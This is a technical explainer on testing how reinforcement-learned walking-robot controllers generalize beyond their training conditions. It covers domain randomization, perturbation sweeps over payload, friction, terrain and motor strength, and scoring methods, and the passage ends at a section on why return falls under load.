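# Measuring how learned control policies generalize beyond their training conditions: sweeps over payload, terrain and other perturbations

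## Trained controllers and the conditions they were trained on

A control policy is a function that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. In walking robots, this function is now usually a neural network trained by trial and error in a physics simulator before it runs on a real robot. The simulator includes only the conditions its builders put there. Outside it, the robot may have to carry a heavier load than any in training, or cross wet leaves with a worn knee motor. Generalization is how well the policy copes with such conditions. A common way to measure it is a perturbation sweep, which involves keeping the trained policy fixed, changing a physical condition in steps until it is beyond anything in training, and recording performance at each step.

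*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to build walking controllers, and formal verification of these controllers as an open problem. For most learned policies, the evidence therefore has to come from testing instead of proof.

### Learning to walk in a simulator

Much current work follows the recipe in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), which trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to follow velocity commands over rough ground. Fifty times a second, the policy receives an observation and returns a target angle for each joint. The observation is a list of numbers giving the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, each joint's angle and speed, the policy's previous output,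 the commanded velocity, and 108 height measurements of the nearby ground.

A simple feedback rule, the PD controller, converts targets into torques. In the form that *GS-Playground* (2026) gives for two current robots, the torque at a joint is

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

where q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring and the second damps the motion. Load enters here. A spring under more weight sags further, so the policy has to set its targets further past the angle it needs. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, used a gain k_p of 25 on the Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped. At that gain, five extra newton metres at a joint call for about 0.2 radians of extra offset, or 11 degrees.

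Reinforcement learning tunes the network to collect reward, a score that the simulator computes at every step. The main term in Rudin and colleagues' reward is exp(−‖v_cmd − v‖² / 0.25), where v_cmd is the commanded horizontal velocity and v the actual one. A perfect match scores 1, an error of half a metre per second scores 0.37, and an error of one metre per second scores about 0.02. A similar term at half the weight covers turning. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) uses the same two terms with the same relative weights. Penalties discourage bouncing, high torques, jerky changes of target and leg collisions. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) found that a policy trained with the full penalties from the start learned to stay in place, so they started the penalties small and raised them on a schedule. The return is the sum of rewards over one rollout,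 which is one run from a starting state to success, a fall or a time limit.

The usual learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The current policy controls the simulated robots for a fraction of a second, and a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each situation should lead to. PPO then makes actions that turned out better than estimated more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. This cycle repeats throughout training. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 robots in parallel for 24 steps per update, and 1,500 updates took under twenty minutes on one graphics processor. That is about 147 million steps, or 820 hours of simulated walking. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) still uses the same number of robots and steps per update, and NVIDIA's simulator *Isaac Lab* (2025) makes the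 approach available for general use.

### Contexts, inside and outside the training range

This reward doesn't include the load on the robot's back, and the observation usually doesn't either. The load is a simulator setting that affects the robot only through the physics. The standard formalism for such settings is the contextual Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces to work by Hallak and others in 2015.

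An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p for the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r. The contextual version adds a context c, which collects the physical settings: payload, friction, terrain, motor strength. Each context has its own dynamics p_c. In the version that Queeney and colleagues use, the reward is the same in every context, so the task stays put while the physics changes. The performance of a policy π in context c is

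J(π, c) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where s and a are the states and actions that π produces under p_c, and E is the average over starting states and random noise. The discount γ is slightly below 1. At Rudin and colleagues' value of 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Set γ to 1, stop at the end of the rollout, and the sum inside the brackets is the plain return.

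Kirk and colleagues define the context as constant throughout a rollout, which separates it from noise. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two by time scale in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The error in a joint sensor changes at every step, whereas the robot's mass is a lasting property of the environment. Experimenters sometimes deliberately change the context during a rollout, for instance by adding the payload halfway through.

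Queeney and colleagues write C_ID for the set of contexts covered in training and C_OOD for the rest of the context space C. Contexts in C_ID are in-distribution and those in C_OOD are out-of-distribution. Whether a given load is in-distribution therefore depends on how the particular policy was trained, not on the load alone. In their experiments, a 9 kg load was out-of-distribution for policies trained with −1 to 3 kg of added mass, but in-distribution for new policies trained with −1 to 9 kg. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), a study of robots walking along narrow beams, 8 kg was inside the training range and 10 to 12 kg was outside it.

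*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) calls a test interpolation when its parameters resemble those seen in training and extrapolation when they differ. If training loads ranged from −1 to 3 kg, a test at 1.37 kg is interpolation even if that exact load never came up, because similar loads did. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses the same distinction and draws three disjoint sets of contexts, for training, interpolation and extrapolation.

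A combination of parameter values can be new to a policy even when each value appeared in training. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy trained with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Training never included both at 0.5. They call testing on such a combination combinatorial interpolation, and a test that varies one parameter at a time would not cover it.

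### Domain randomization

The commonest way to widen the training set is domain randomization: the simulator draws the physical parameters at random from fixed ranges, so that different simulated robots train under different physics. Queeney and colleagues used these ranges for the Go2:

| Parameter | Number of values | Nominal value | Training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction multiple | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 to 4.50 |
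| Added body mass (kg) | 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 to 3.00 |
| Motor strength multiple | 12, one per joint | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Joint angle bias (rad) | 12, one per joint | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

A negative added mass means the robot is lighter than its nominal model. The table does not list terrain because it was a held-out axis, one that training never varied. These policies all trained on flat, solid floor. Rudin and colleagues, by contrast, trained their policies on stairs and slopes, with friction between 0.5 and 1.25 and a push every ten seconds, but did not vary the load.

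Training ranges differ a good deal between groups. *A Trainable CPG Framework* uses at most 2 kg of added mass, while Kumar and colleagues went up to 6 kg on a robot that weighs about 12 kg. Friction ranges are harder to compare, since some tables list a coefficient and others a multiple of a nominal value. Stating that a policy was trained with domain randomization is nearly uninformative without the ranges.

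Even a full table can mislead readers about which conditions the policy encountered in training. Suppose the simulator draws the twelve motor strengths independently and uniformly. The chance that all twelve fall below 0.90, as they might on a robot with a low battery, is (1/4)^12, or about one in 17 million. Such a robot is in-distribution by the definition above because training could have produced it, but it would almost certainly be missing from a training run with a few hundred thousand rollouts.

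Randomization also has a drawback. A policy without memory or an estimate of the context has to use the same gait for light and heavy loads. Frey and colleagues describe the result as an average solution, resilient but not tailored to the particular robot and ground.

### Adapting to the unknown, or preparing for the worst

An adaptation module is meant to tailor the policy's behavior to the robot's current conditions. Kumar and colleagues trained theirs in two phases. In the first, a teacher policy receives privileged information available only in a simulator. This consists of 17 numbers describing payload, friction and similar conditions, which an encoder network compresses into 8. A real robot cannot read the 17 numbers, so in the second phase the adaptation module, another network, learns to estimate the 8 compressed ones from the last half second of joint readings and commands. This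 is possible because a loaded or slipping leg does not move exactly as commanded. The policy combined with this estimate is called the student. During the second phase the robot walks using the module's own imperfect estimates, so that the module learns from stumbles as well as flawless walking. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) follows the same logic, freezing the policy and updating only the estimator on rollouts that the estimator helped to produce. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) merges the phases and trains the two policies side by side. Queeney and colleagues note that the module learns only from in-distribution histories. It will still output 8 numbers for a robot under an unfamiliar load, but its training does not ensure that they are reliable.

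Domain randomization maximizes the average of J(π, c) over the training contexts, whereas robust reinforcement learning maximizes the lowest value that J can take over a set of possible dynamics. Finding that minimum exactly takes a lot of computation, so a common substitute is an adversary, a second policy rewarded for reducing the first one's return. The adversary in Queeney and colleagues' work shoves the robot during 5 per cent of the training data and learns which direction does most harm, while the strength of the shoves grows over training to a velocity change of one metre per second. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports that an adversary lengthened a two-legged robot's average time to fall under constant outside forces by about 15 per cent. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*,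 note that the contest between the two learners can make training unstable, and that a policy trained for the worst case tends to be overcautious in ordinary conditions. The choice of adversary also involves an assumption, since shoves to the body resemble some real disturbances more than others. Whether training against them helps a robot carry a heavy pack needs to be tested.

### The sweep, step by step

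A sweep is such a test, and the procedure is much the same whichever method produced the policy:

1. Freeze the policy. From here on no weight in any of its networks changes.
2. Choose a perturbation axis, for example added mass in kilograms, and a list of values that starts inside the training range and runs past its edge. Fix the other settings, or draw them from a stated distribution.
3. Set the simulator to the first value and run many rollouts from different starting states.
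4. Score each rollout, by its return or by a plain criterion such as reaching the far side without a fall, and average the scores. With return as the score, this average is an estimate of J(π, c) at that context.
5. Move to the next value and repeat.

A sweep produces a curve of performance against the perturbation. For stairs, Rudin and colleagues commanded a forward speed of 0.75 metres per second, raised the step height, and counted a success when the robot crossed without its body touching anything. *ADAPT* (2026) swept the force on a humanoid's torso from 0 to 60 newtons. Training had stopped at 40, so the last third of the range was extrapolation. A sweep over two variables produces a grid, such as the 49 combinations of beam width and payload tested in the beam-walking study.

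A policy with frozen weights can still use an adaptation module, whose estimate of the context changes as the robot walks while the network that produces it stays the same. A sweep does exclude fine-tuning, which changes the weights using data from the test condition. Kirk and colleagues call this no-retraining rule zero-shot. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) is not zero-shot, since its method keeps adapting the policy to the real robot through a learned model of the dynamics. That may well give a better robot, but testing it measures how fast a policy can improve rather than how well it handles a new condition without retraining. A robot that falls on its first step with a new load may not get to collect the data it needs to improve.

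### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Chance enters a sweep at two places, and researchers use the word "seed" for both. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. The training seed fixes one training run: the initial weights of the network, the contexts that the simulator draws, the exploratory variation in the actions. Change it, and the same code produces a different policy. The evaluation seed fixes the starting state and the noise of one test rollout. Change that, and the same policy gets another attempt. (In video-game benchmarks a seed often generates the level itself, which makes it a context.)

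Testing one trained policy repeatedly does not show how much results vary between training runs. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) compares six configurations by testing one trained network of each from eight starts. At a commanded speed of four metres per second, one network fell in three of the eight trials and another fell in one. A second training run of either configuration might have reversed that order, and the likelihood of a reversal can't be estimated from one network per configuration. When Rudin and colleagues compared different numbers of parallel robots, they repeated the training five times and plotted the spread along with the mean.

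## Choosing what to vary and how far

Someone planning a sweep starts with a concern, such as whether the robot can carry a heavy pack up a wet ramp, and must translate it into simulator settings. Those settings limit what the sweep can find. For example, a sweep over mass alone won't reveal a weakness on ramps. A 5 kg load is also hard to interpret without knowing the robot's own weight and where the load is placed.

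### Setting the axes in a simulator

These are the common axes for walking robots:

| Axis | What changes in the simulator | Unit | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added load | Mass of the trunk | kg, or a multiple of a stated mass | Robot's total mass |
| Centre-of-mass offset | Position of the trunk's centre of mass | m | Direction, and the load that goes with it |
| Friction | Coefficient at the foot | None | How the simulator combines foot and ground |
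| Motor strength | Factor on joint torque | None | Which joints, and whether the torque limit changes too |
| Slope | Tilt of the ground | Degrees | Uphill, downhill or sideways |
| Step height | Rise of each stair | m | Depth of the tread |
| Roughness | Amplitude of a height field | m | Horizontal spacing of its points |

Studies differ even in how they add mass. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the added mass between −1 and 5 kg in training, to allow for the navigation equipment the robot would carry. *CARO* (2026) instead multiplies the mass of the trunk, which normally weighs 5.6 kg. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, multiply the mass of every part of their simulated walkers, including the legs. So "mass × 2" adds 5.6 kg to the trunk in *CARO*, but in *Dynamics Are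 Learned, Not Told* it also doubles the mass of the legs, which makes them harder to swing.

A load also makes the body harder to rotate. Simulators store this property separately, as rotational inertia, and code that changes only the mass leaves it at its old value. A real pack also usually doesn't sit exactly at the centre of mass. If a 5 kg load sits 10 cm behind the centre of mass of an 11.6 kg robot, the combined centre moves back by 5 × 0.10 / 16.6 = 0.03 m. If the front and rear feet stand 40 cm apart, the rear legs then carry 57.5 per cent of the weight. A mass sweep with the offset fixed at zero doesn't test the effect of this shift.

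"Friction" can refer to two quantities. In most walking studies it is the grip between foot and ground, but in two of the tasks that Packer and colleagues built it is the sliding friction inside the joints. Simulators compute ground friction from one value for the foot and one for the ground. Some average the two values, while others multiply them or take the larger, so setting the ground's value to 0.2 doesn't guarantee a contact coefficient of 0.2.

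Studies usually vary motor strength by multiplying the torque by a factor. With a PD controller, a factor of 0.8 has the same effect as cutting both gains by a fifth, so the joints become softer under any load. A paper could also use "weak motors" to mean a lower torque limit, which has no effect until a joint needs more torque than the new limit allows.

For slopes, the unit matters more as the ground gets steeper. In *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations*, Castillo, Lodha and Hereid (2025) trained the two-legged robot Digit in simulation on slopes from −0.2 to 0.2 but gave no unit. A slope of 0.2 is about 11 degrees whether it is measured in radians or as rise over run, but a slope of 0.8 would be 46 degrees if measured in radians and 39 degrees if measured as rise over run. Stairs need two numbers, step height and tread depth, because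 25 cm steps make a 40-degree staircase with 30 cm treads and a 27-degree one with 50 cm treads.

Roughness is the easiest axis to report badly. Simulated rough ground is often a height field, a grid of points with a height at each, and the amplitude gives only the vertical part. Suppose the generator draws every height at random between −5 and +5 cm. If the points are 10 cm apart, the ground between two neighbours can slope by up to 45 degrees, and the average height difference of 3.3 cm corresponds to 18 degrees. Move the points 40 cm apart and the same amplitude produces slopes of at most 14 degrees, with the average difference corresponding to 5. The size of the foot matters as well. Digit's feet are about 5 cm wide, so on a 2 cm grid they would mostly rest across the peaks. (The robot's own map of the ground has a separate spacing. Castillo and colleagues gave Digit a map with 5 cm cells,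 and found that a policy with 10 cm cells learned less well.)

Some kinds of ground don't fit on a roughness scale. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (Angarola, Affonso and Becker, 2025) varies the amplitude of waves, the spacing of stepping stones and the height of boxes in a grid. A gap between stones and a wave can't be compared in a common unit, so each type of terrain needs its own axis.

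### Wider ranges, held-out axes and new combinations

A test condition can be new to a policy in three ways, and a good score on one kind of test is weak evidence that the policy will do well on the others.

A wider-range test takes a quantity that varied in training and sets it beyond its training range. A policy trained with loads up to 5 kg and tested at 8 kg has at least been trained to carry varying loads, and its adaptation module, if it has one, has been trained to estimate them.

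A policy gets no practice with variation along a held-out axis. *PACE* (2026), for example, trained every policy on flat ground, then walked a real robot over flagstones, lawn, sand, gravel and large rocks. Training on a flat floor gives a policy no reason to react to the shape of the ground.

To test a policy on a new combination of familiar values, the experimenter has to leave a region out of training on purpose, for instance by never drawing a load above 3 kg together with a slope above 10 degrees. Otherwise, a simulator that draws every parameter independently could produce any combination during training.

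Some combinations of test conditions are impossible for any policy. A robot that relies on friction can hold its position on a slope only if the friction coefficient is at least the tangent of the slope angle. Training might well include a friction coefficient of 0.2 on flat ground and a 15-degree slope with good grip, but any such robot would slide on a 15-degree slope with a coefficient of 0.2, because the tangent of 15 degrees is 0.27.

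*CARO* combines two of these tests in one grid. It trained its policies only on flat terrain, then evaluated them on every combination of five trunk masses and five terrains. Only the mass is new on flat terrain, but the other terrains are new as well. A fall under a heavy load on rough terrain therefore has two possible causes, and only the score on the same terrain at normal mass can help to separate them.

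### When one axis stands in for another

A held-out axis may be less new than it looks, because different physical changes can have similar effects on the robot. Load and motor strength show this well. Let a robot of mass M carry a load m on N legs, and let d be the horizontal distance from each knee to its foot. Each knee needs a torque of (M + m)gd/N to hold still. With gain k_p and motor strength s, the policy has to set the knee's target past its actual angle by

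offset = (M + m) g d / (N k_p s)

Lowering the motor strength s has the same effect on this offset as raising the mass m. On an 11.6 kg robot, motors at 80 per cent strength require the same offset as a 2.9 kg load. Training a policy with weak motors and no load therefore partly prepares it to carry a load. It prepares the policy more if all the joints share one strength factor, because twelve independent factors are almost never all low at once.

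Extra load isn't fully equivalent to weaker motors, because it also adds inertia. Pushes resemble load more loosely, because the legs briefly have to produce larger forces than usual. Pushes also resemble slopes. Gravity pulls an 11.6 kg robot down a 10-degree slope with a steady force of 20 newtons, and a shove that changes the robot's speed by one metre per second is equivalent to applying that force for about 0.6 seconds.

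Xu and colleagues found this kind of overlap in a trained network. They randomized mass during training but kept joint damping, a resistance that grows with joint speed, fixed. They then ran the robot with other damping values and looked at the output of the encoder, the network that summarizes recent motion for the policy. The outputs lined up in order of damping, though damping had never varied in training. They attribute this to both changes appearing to the encoder as resistance to motion. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the encoder's output. Such projections can distort distances, and this one does not measure how well the robot walks. They also report that the transfer fails when the property varied in training affects the motion much less than the new one does.

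Their walking results fit that limit. With mass held out and other properties randomized, an ordinary domain-randomized policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored 3,011 at normal mass and 809 at double mass. With damping held out, the same method on the two-legged Walker2d scored 4,696 at normal damping and 4,651 at 2.2 times that. The Walker2d result could mean that randomizing the other properties prepared the policy for changes in damping, or that damping in this range hardly matters to Walker2d. Testing a policy trained without randomization could have shown which explanation was right, but the comparison didn't include one.

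Elsewhere the evidence for transfer is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that training with varied dynamics often also helped against sensor and motor noise. One method in *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) trained policies against an adversary that mixed its own commands into theirs. In tests with varied mass and friction, these policies did worse on average than policies with no robust training.

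To check for overlap, one can train three groups of policies, with several training seeds in each, and sweep all of them along the held-out axis:

1. Policies trained at the nominal condition, with no randomization.
2. Policies trained with the usual randomization, except on the held-out axis.
3. Policies trained like those in group 2, but with the suspected stand-in, such as motor strength, also fixed.

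If the nominal policies already do well, the axis is easy and is a poor test of generalization. If they fail where group 2 succeeds, the randomization has covered part of the axis. A drop in performance from group 2 to group 3 then suggests that the stand-in provided that coverage. Because any reduction in variety might cause a drop, a further group with some unrelated property fixed is a useful comparison.

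### Fixed, random and extreme conditions

Packer and colleagues introduced a simple design for choosing how far to vary physical parameters. They made three versions of each of six simulated control tasks, which range from balancing a pole on a cart to running. The fixed version keeps every parameter at its default. The random version draws each parameter from an interval around the default at the start of every episode. The extreme version draws each one from the two intervals just outside the random version's range. In the Hopper task, torso density is 1,000 in the fixed version, 750 to 1,250 in the random one, and either 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in the extreme one. Motor power and joint friction vary in the same way.

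The researchers set these ranges by hand, so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. They trained on each version for 15,000 episodes, tested on all three for 1,000 episodes, and repeated the whole procedure five times. Success in the running tasks meant covering 20 metres. Three numbers summarize the nine pairs of training and test versions:

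- **Default** is the success rate when training and testing both use the fixed version.
- **Interpolation** is the success rate when both use the random version.
- **Extrapolation** is the geometric mean of three success rates: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme.

| Policy | Default (%) | Interpolation (%) | Extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all six tasks | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
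| A2C, all six tasks | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| EPOpt with PPO, all six tasks | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| PPO, Hopper only | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |

A2C is another standard learning algorithm. EPOpt trains on the worst tenth of episodes to make the policy more robust. All four rows use the simpler of two network designs. EPOpt beat plain PPO here but mostly failed to learn when combined with A2C. The paper concluded that the plain algorithms generalized better overall.

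Two of the extrapolation score's three parts come from policies trained on the fixed version, so the score isn't the success rate of a randomized policy in extreme conditions. The researchers chose the ranges to make the fixed-version policies fail, so those policies were bound to do badly. Only the random-to-extreme rate is relevant to a question about domain randomization.

The extreme version also moves every parameter out of range at once. If the range of each of Hopper's three parameters is divided into low, middle and high, there are 27 combinations. The random version covers the one where all three parameters are in the middle, and the extreme version covers the eight where each is either low or high. The other 18, six with one parameter outside the middle range and twelve with two, are never tested. When Hopper's success falls to 10.4 per cent, there is no way to tell whether density,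 power or joint friction caused the drop, or whether it took all three.

These results are dated. An episode of the running tasks lasts at most 1,000 steps, so training took no more than 15 million steps, about a tenth of what Rudin and colleagues used for one walking policy. We can infer little about current controllers from the percentages, but the separation of fixed, random and extreme conditions is still useful.

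Castillo and colleagues were more cautious with Digit and said they widened the terrain ranges by 20 per cent. In their table, however, the highest stair rises by only 10 per cent, from 25 to 27.5 cm, while the lowest drops from 5 to 2.5 cm. Each end of almost every range moves by a tenth of the upper limit, which may be where the 20 per cent comes from. Success stayed high on hills and square steps and fell slightly on slopes and stairs.

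The difficulty of this test depends on how the researchers sampled the new terrains. In training, step heights followed a bell curve cut off at the limits. If the test used the same curve over the whole widened range, only about 13 per cent of staircases had a step height outside the training limits, and a high success rate would mostly reflect success on stairs within those limits. Sampling only from the added parts of the range, or reporting their results separately, avoids this problem. But widening two ranges together can make a bigger difference than 10 per cent suggests. The steepest possible staircase went from 40 to 48 degrees because the steps became higher and the treads shorter.

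Zouitine and colleagues provide ready-made ranges in RRLS, a suite of six simulated tasks. Most tasks have sets that vary one, two and three parameters. For Hopper, the first set varies ground friction, the second adds torso mass, and the third adds thigh mass. The suite tests the policy at every point on a regular mesh over the set, so unlike Packer and colleagues' extreme version, it includes conditions where one parameter is far from normal and the others are not. The domain-randomized policies were also trained on the whole set, so the mesh tests how well they interpolate, whereas it mostly tests extrapolation for a policy trained at the reference values.

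The ranges need checking against the reference values before use. In RRLS, the torso mass of Ant, a four-legged robot, has a reference value of 0.33 and goes up to 3.0, about nine times as much. Hopper's torso has a reference mass of 3.53 but a range of 0.1 to 3.0, so every test uses a torso lighter than the standard one, and none shows how well a policy carries heavy loads.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger suite of over sixty tasks, with disturbances to observations, actions and physics. In one setting, gravity varies between 9.81 and 19.82 metres per second squared, from normal to about double. Another varies the length of Hopper's torso between 0.3 and 0.5. The experiments with these settings applied the changes during both training and testing, so the results show how well methods learn under variation, not how well they generalize beyond it. Gu and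 colleagues warn that the choice of disturbance parameters can significantly affect how an algorithm is evaluated, and it can even decide which of two methods scores higher.

### Where a load becomes impossible

Physics offers another way to decide where a mass sweep should stop. The knee torque from the overlap calculation has to stay below the motor's limit τ_max, which gives a largest load of

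m_max = N τ_max / (g d) − M

This example uses the 11.6 kg robot from *PACE* and assumes that each knee motor can produce 30 newton metres and that the upper and lower leg are each 20 cm long. For a real robot, these values should come from the maker's data sheet. With the foot under the hip and each half of the leg at 45 degrees, the knee is 14 cm in front of the foot. A trotting robot stands on two legs at a time, so N is 2 and the largest load is 31.6 kg. Standing still on all four legs, the same robot could hold 75 kg.

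No policy can hold that posture on two legs with a load above this bound, but some loads below it may also be impossible. In a trot, the force on each foot rises and falls during a step. If it follows half a sine wave, its peak is about 1.57 times its average, and keeping that peak within the motor's limit lowers the maximum load to about 16 kg. Hip torque, overheating and an off-centre load can lower it further.

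The bound also depends on posture. Straightening the legs from 45 to 30 degrees raises the two-leg limit from 31.6 to almost 50 kg, and a completely straight leg needs no knee torque. A policy might learn to walk stiffly under a heavy load, so the calculation should use the straightest leg that the task allows, for instance one that can still bend enough to clear a stair.

The simulator's torque limit and the limits on the policy's output are both worth checking in the code. If the simulator doesn't enforce the torque limit, the simulated robot can carry loads that the real motors couldn't, and the results for the heaviest loads are meaningless. At a gain of 25, producing 30 newton metres takes a target 1.2 radians (69 degrees) past the joint's actual angle. If the code clips targets to a narrower range, the robot will fail at a lighter load than its motors could handle.

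Experiments can supply a lower bound on what a robot can carry, because a load that any controller has carried is possible. *PACE* added weight to a real robot until it could no longer finish the course. The baseline policy managed 7.5 kg and fell at 8 kg, while the best policy walked with 11.5 kg, almost the robot's own weight. If the experimenters had tested only the baseline, they might have mistaken 8 kg for the hardware's limit. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, the ordinary randomized policy failed every trial with 15 kg added, but a policy adapted with about half an hour of real-world data succeeded in four out of five. The adapted policy wasn't zero-shot, but its success shows that the robot can carry the load.

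A sensible mass sweep starts inside the training range and ends somewhat past the heaviest load the robot can carry with any available controller, or at the torque bound if that is lower. The axis should also show the loads expected in use, since failure at 11 kg may not matter for a robot that will only carry a 2 kg camera.

### Step size and cost

In the payload test with the baseline, the last success and the first failure were half a kilogram apart, so the experimenters could locate the change only to within that step. A sweep can start with 2 kg steps to find roughly where performance drops, then use smaller steps in that range. Sampling noise limits how small the steps can usefully be. With 100 rollouts and a success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a smaller difference between neighbouring loads could easily be due to chance.

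*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) divides each type of uneven terrain into ten difficulty levels and finds the hardest passable one by binary search, which takes at most four tests instead of ten. The search is reliable only if a policy that passes one level would also pass all the easier ones, but learned policies sometimes fail on easier ground.

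Cost grows quickly with the number of axes. With k axes at n values each, one of them the nominal value:

- varying one axis at a time takes k(n − 1) + 1 contexts
- adding every pair of axes takes another k(k − 1)/2 × (n − 1)² contexts
- a full grid takes n^k contexts

The table applies this to the seven axes above at five values each, assuming five training seeds and 100 rollouts of 20 seconds for each policy in each context. The last column uses the simulation speed of Rudin and colleagues' training run, about 2,460 simulated hours per real hour on one graphics processor.

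| Design | Contexts | Rollouts | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis at a time | 29 | 14,500 | 2 minutes |
| All pairs | 365 | 182,500 | 25 minutes |
| Full grid | 78,125 | 39 million | 88 hours |

In simulation, there is rarely a good reason to skip the pairs. *CARO* used 1,024 rollouts in each of its 25 contexts, or 25,600 per policy, which would take minutes at this speed. Even the full grid is feasible, but an eighth axis would multiply its running time by five, to about 18 days. On a real robot, one or two axes may be all that is practical, because someone has to load the robot, start it and pick it up after each fall.

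Varying one condition at a time is best for diagnosis, because any drop in performance has an obvious cause. But it misses failures that occur only when two conditions change together, such as a heavy load on a steep slope. Varying conditions in pairs catches these. If time is short, the pairs to run first, on physical grounds, are load with motor strength, load with slope, and slope with friction. Zhao and colleagues plotted a heat map of body mass against wind for a simulated walker and found that changes in mass hurt performance more than changes in wind.

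Random draws are better suited to estimating average performance over many conditions at once. With one rollout in each of a thousand randomly drawn contexts, the standard error of a policy's average success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, however many axes there are. The draws should follow the conditions expected in use, if those are known. Zhao and colleagues drew all the parameters from a bell curve around the training condition and widened it in stages. This shows how fast performance falls as conditions move further from the training condition, but not which parameter is responsible.

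Random draws are also poor at finding rare failures. With seven independent axes, the chance that a uniform draw falls in the top fifth of every axis is one in 78,125. If a policy fails only in that region, a thousand draws will almost certainly miss the failure, and finding it takes a search aimed at the worst case.

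## Scoring a test run and normalising returns

The experimenter gives each rollout a numerical score. The common scores measure different things and can rank policies differently. In *CARO*, for example, reward per step and success rate ranked two methods in opposite orders. Scores are also hard to compare across loads, because a heavy load lowers some of them even when the robot walks well.

### Success and survival

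A success rate is the share of rollouts that meet a stated criterion. The simplest criterion is survival, meaning the robot stays up until the time limit, but even this needs a definition of falling. In *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026), a run fails if the torso makes contact, the body tilts more than about 60 degrees, or the base height drops below 0.3 m. The height rule could fail a robot that crouches under a heavy load but keeps walking.

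The time limit also affects the measured survival rate. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025) counted falls within 10 seconds, while *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) required 30 seconds without falling or overturning. A robot that falls at random, on average once a minute, would survive 85 per cent of 10-second runs but only 61 per cent of 30-second ones.

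A robot can survive by standing still, so *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports survival and success separately. A run succeeds if the average forward speed, excluding the first 50 steps, is within 15 per cent of the commanded speed. At a command of one metre per second, any average from 0.85 to 1.15 passes, so a robot that lurches between 0.5 and 1.5 can pass.

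Unlike returns, success rates don't depend on the reward function. Packer and colleagues point out that programmers often adjust rewards to help learning, and that two versions of the same task can have different rewards hidden in their code. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) used survival as its main score under disturbances because survival means the same thing for learned and model-based controllers.

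A success rate near 0 or 100 per cent hides small differences between methods. Queeney and colleagues tested three methods on a real Go2 that had to walk six metres. In four moderate conditions, every method succeeded in all 20 trials, but the average times were 8.17, 8.71 and 9.38 seconds. In three harder conditions, the same methods succeeded in 15, 12 and 2 trials out of 15. Time would have been a poor score there, since the third method's average would have come from only two successful trials.

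### Tracking error and energy

Velocity-tracking error is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity, averaged over a run. Forward speed is in metres per second and turning speed in radians per second, so a combined error needs a scale for each. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation* divides the two errors by reference values of 1 m/s and 1 rad/s before squaring and averaging. With a turning reference of 0.5 rad/s, squared turning errors would count four times as much. Any composite score, including the RoboGauge score in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability*, involves a similar choice.

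Percentage changes in error can be misleading without the absolute values. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports that a reward term for motor temperature raised the velocity error on stairs by 18 to 19 per cent. The increase was only 0.02 to 0.03 m/s, at a commanded velocity of 0.8 m/s.

The usual energy score is the cost of transport, E/(mgd), where E is the energy used, m the mass, g the acceleration of gravity and d the distance covered. In a payload sweep, readers need to know whether m includes the load. For a 12 kg robot carrying 9 kg, leaving the load out of m makes the cost of transport 75 per cent higher.

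A policy can score better than another on energy use and still fail more often. *TACT-ful* (2026) tested two policies on a humanoid with 25 kg added at the pelvis. One used 257 watts and succeeded in 47.5 per cent of runs, while the other used 283 watts and succeeded in 60 per cent.

### Why return falls under a load

The return is a convenient score because the simulator already computes it for training. But it combines tracking, penalties and survival time, and adding a payload changes the penalties.

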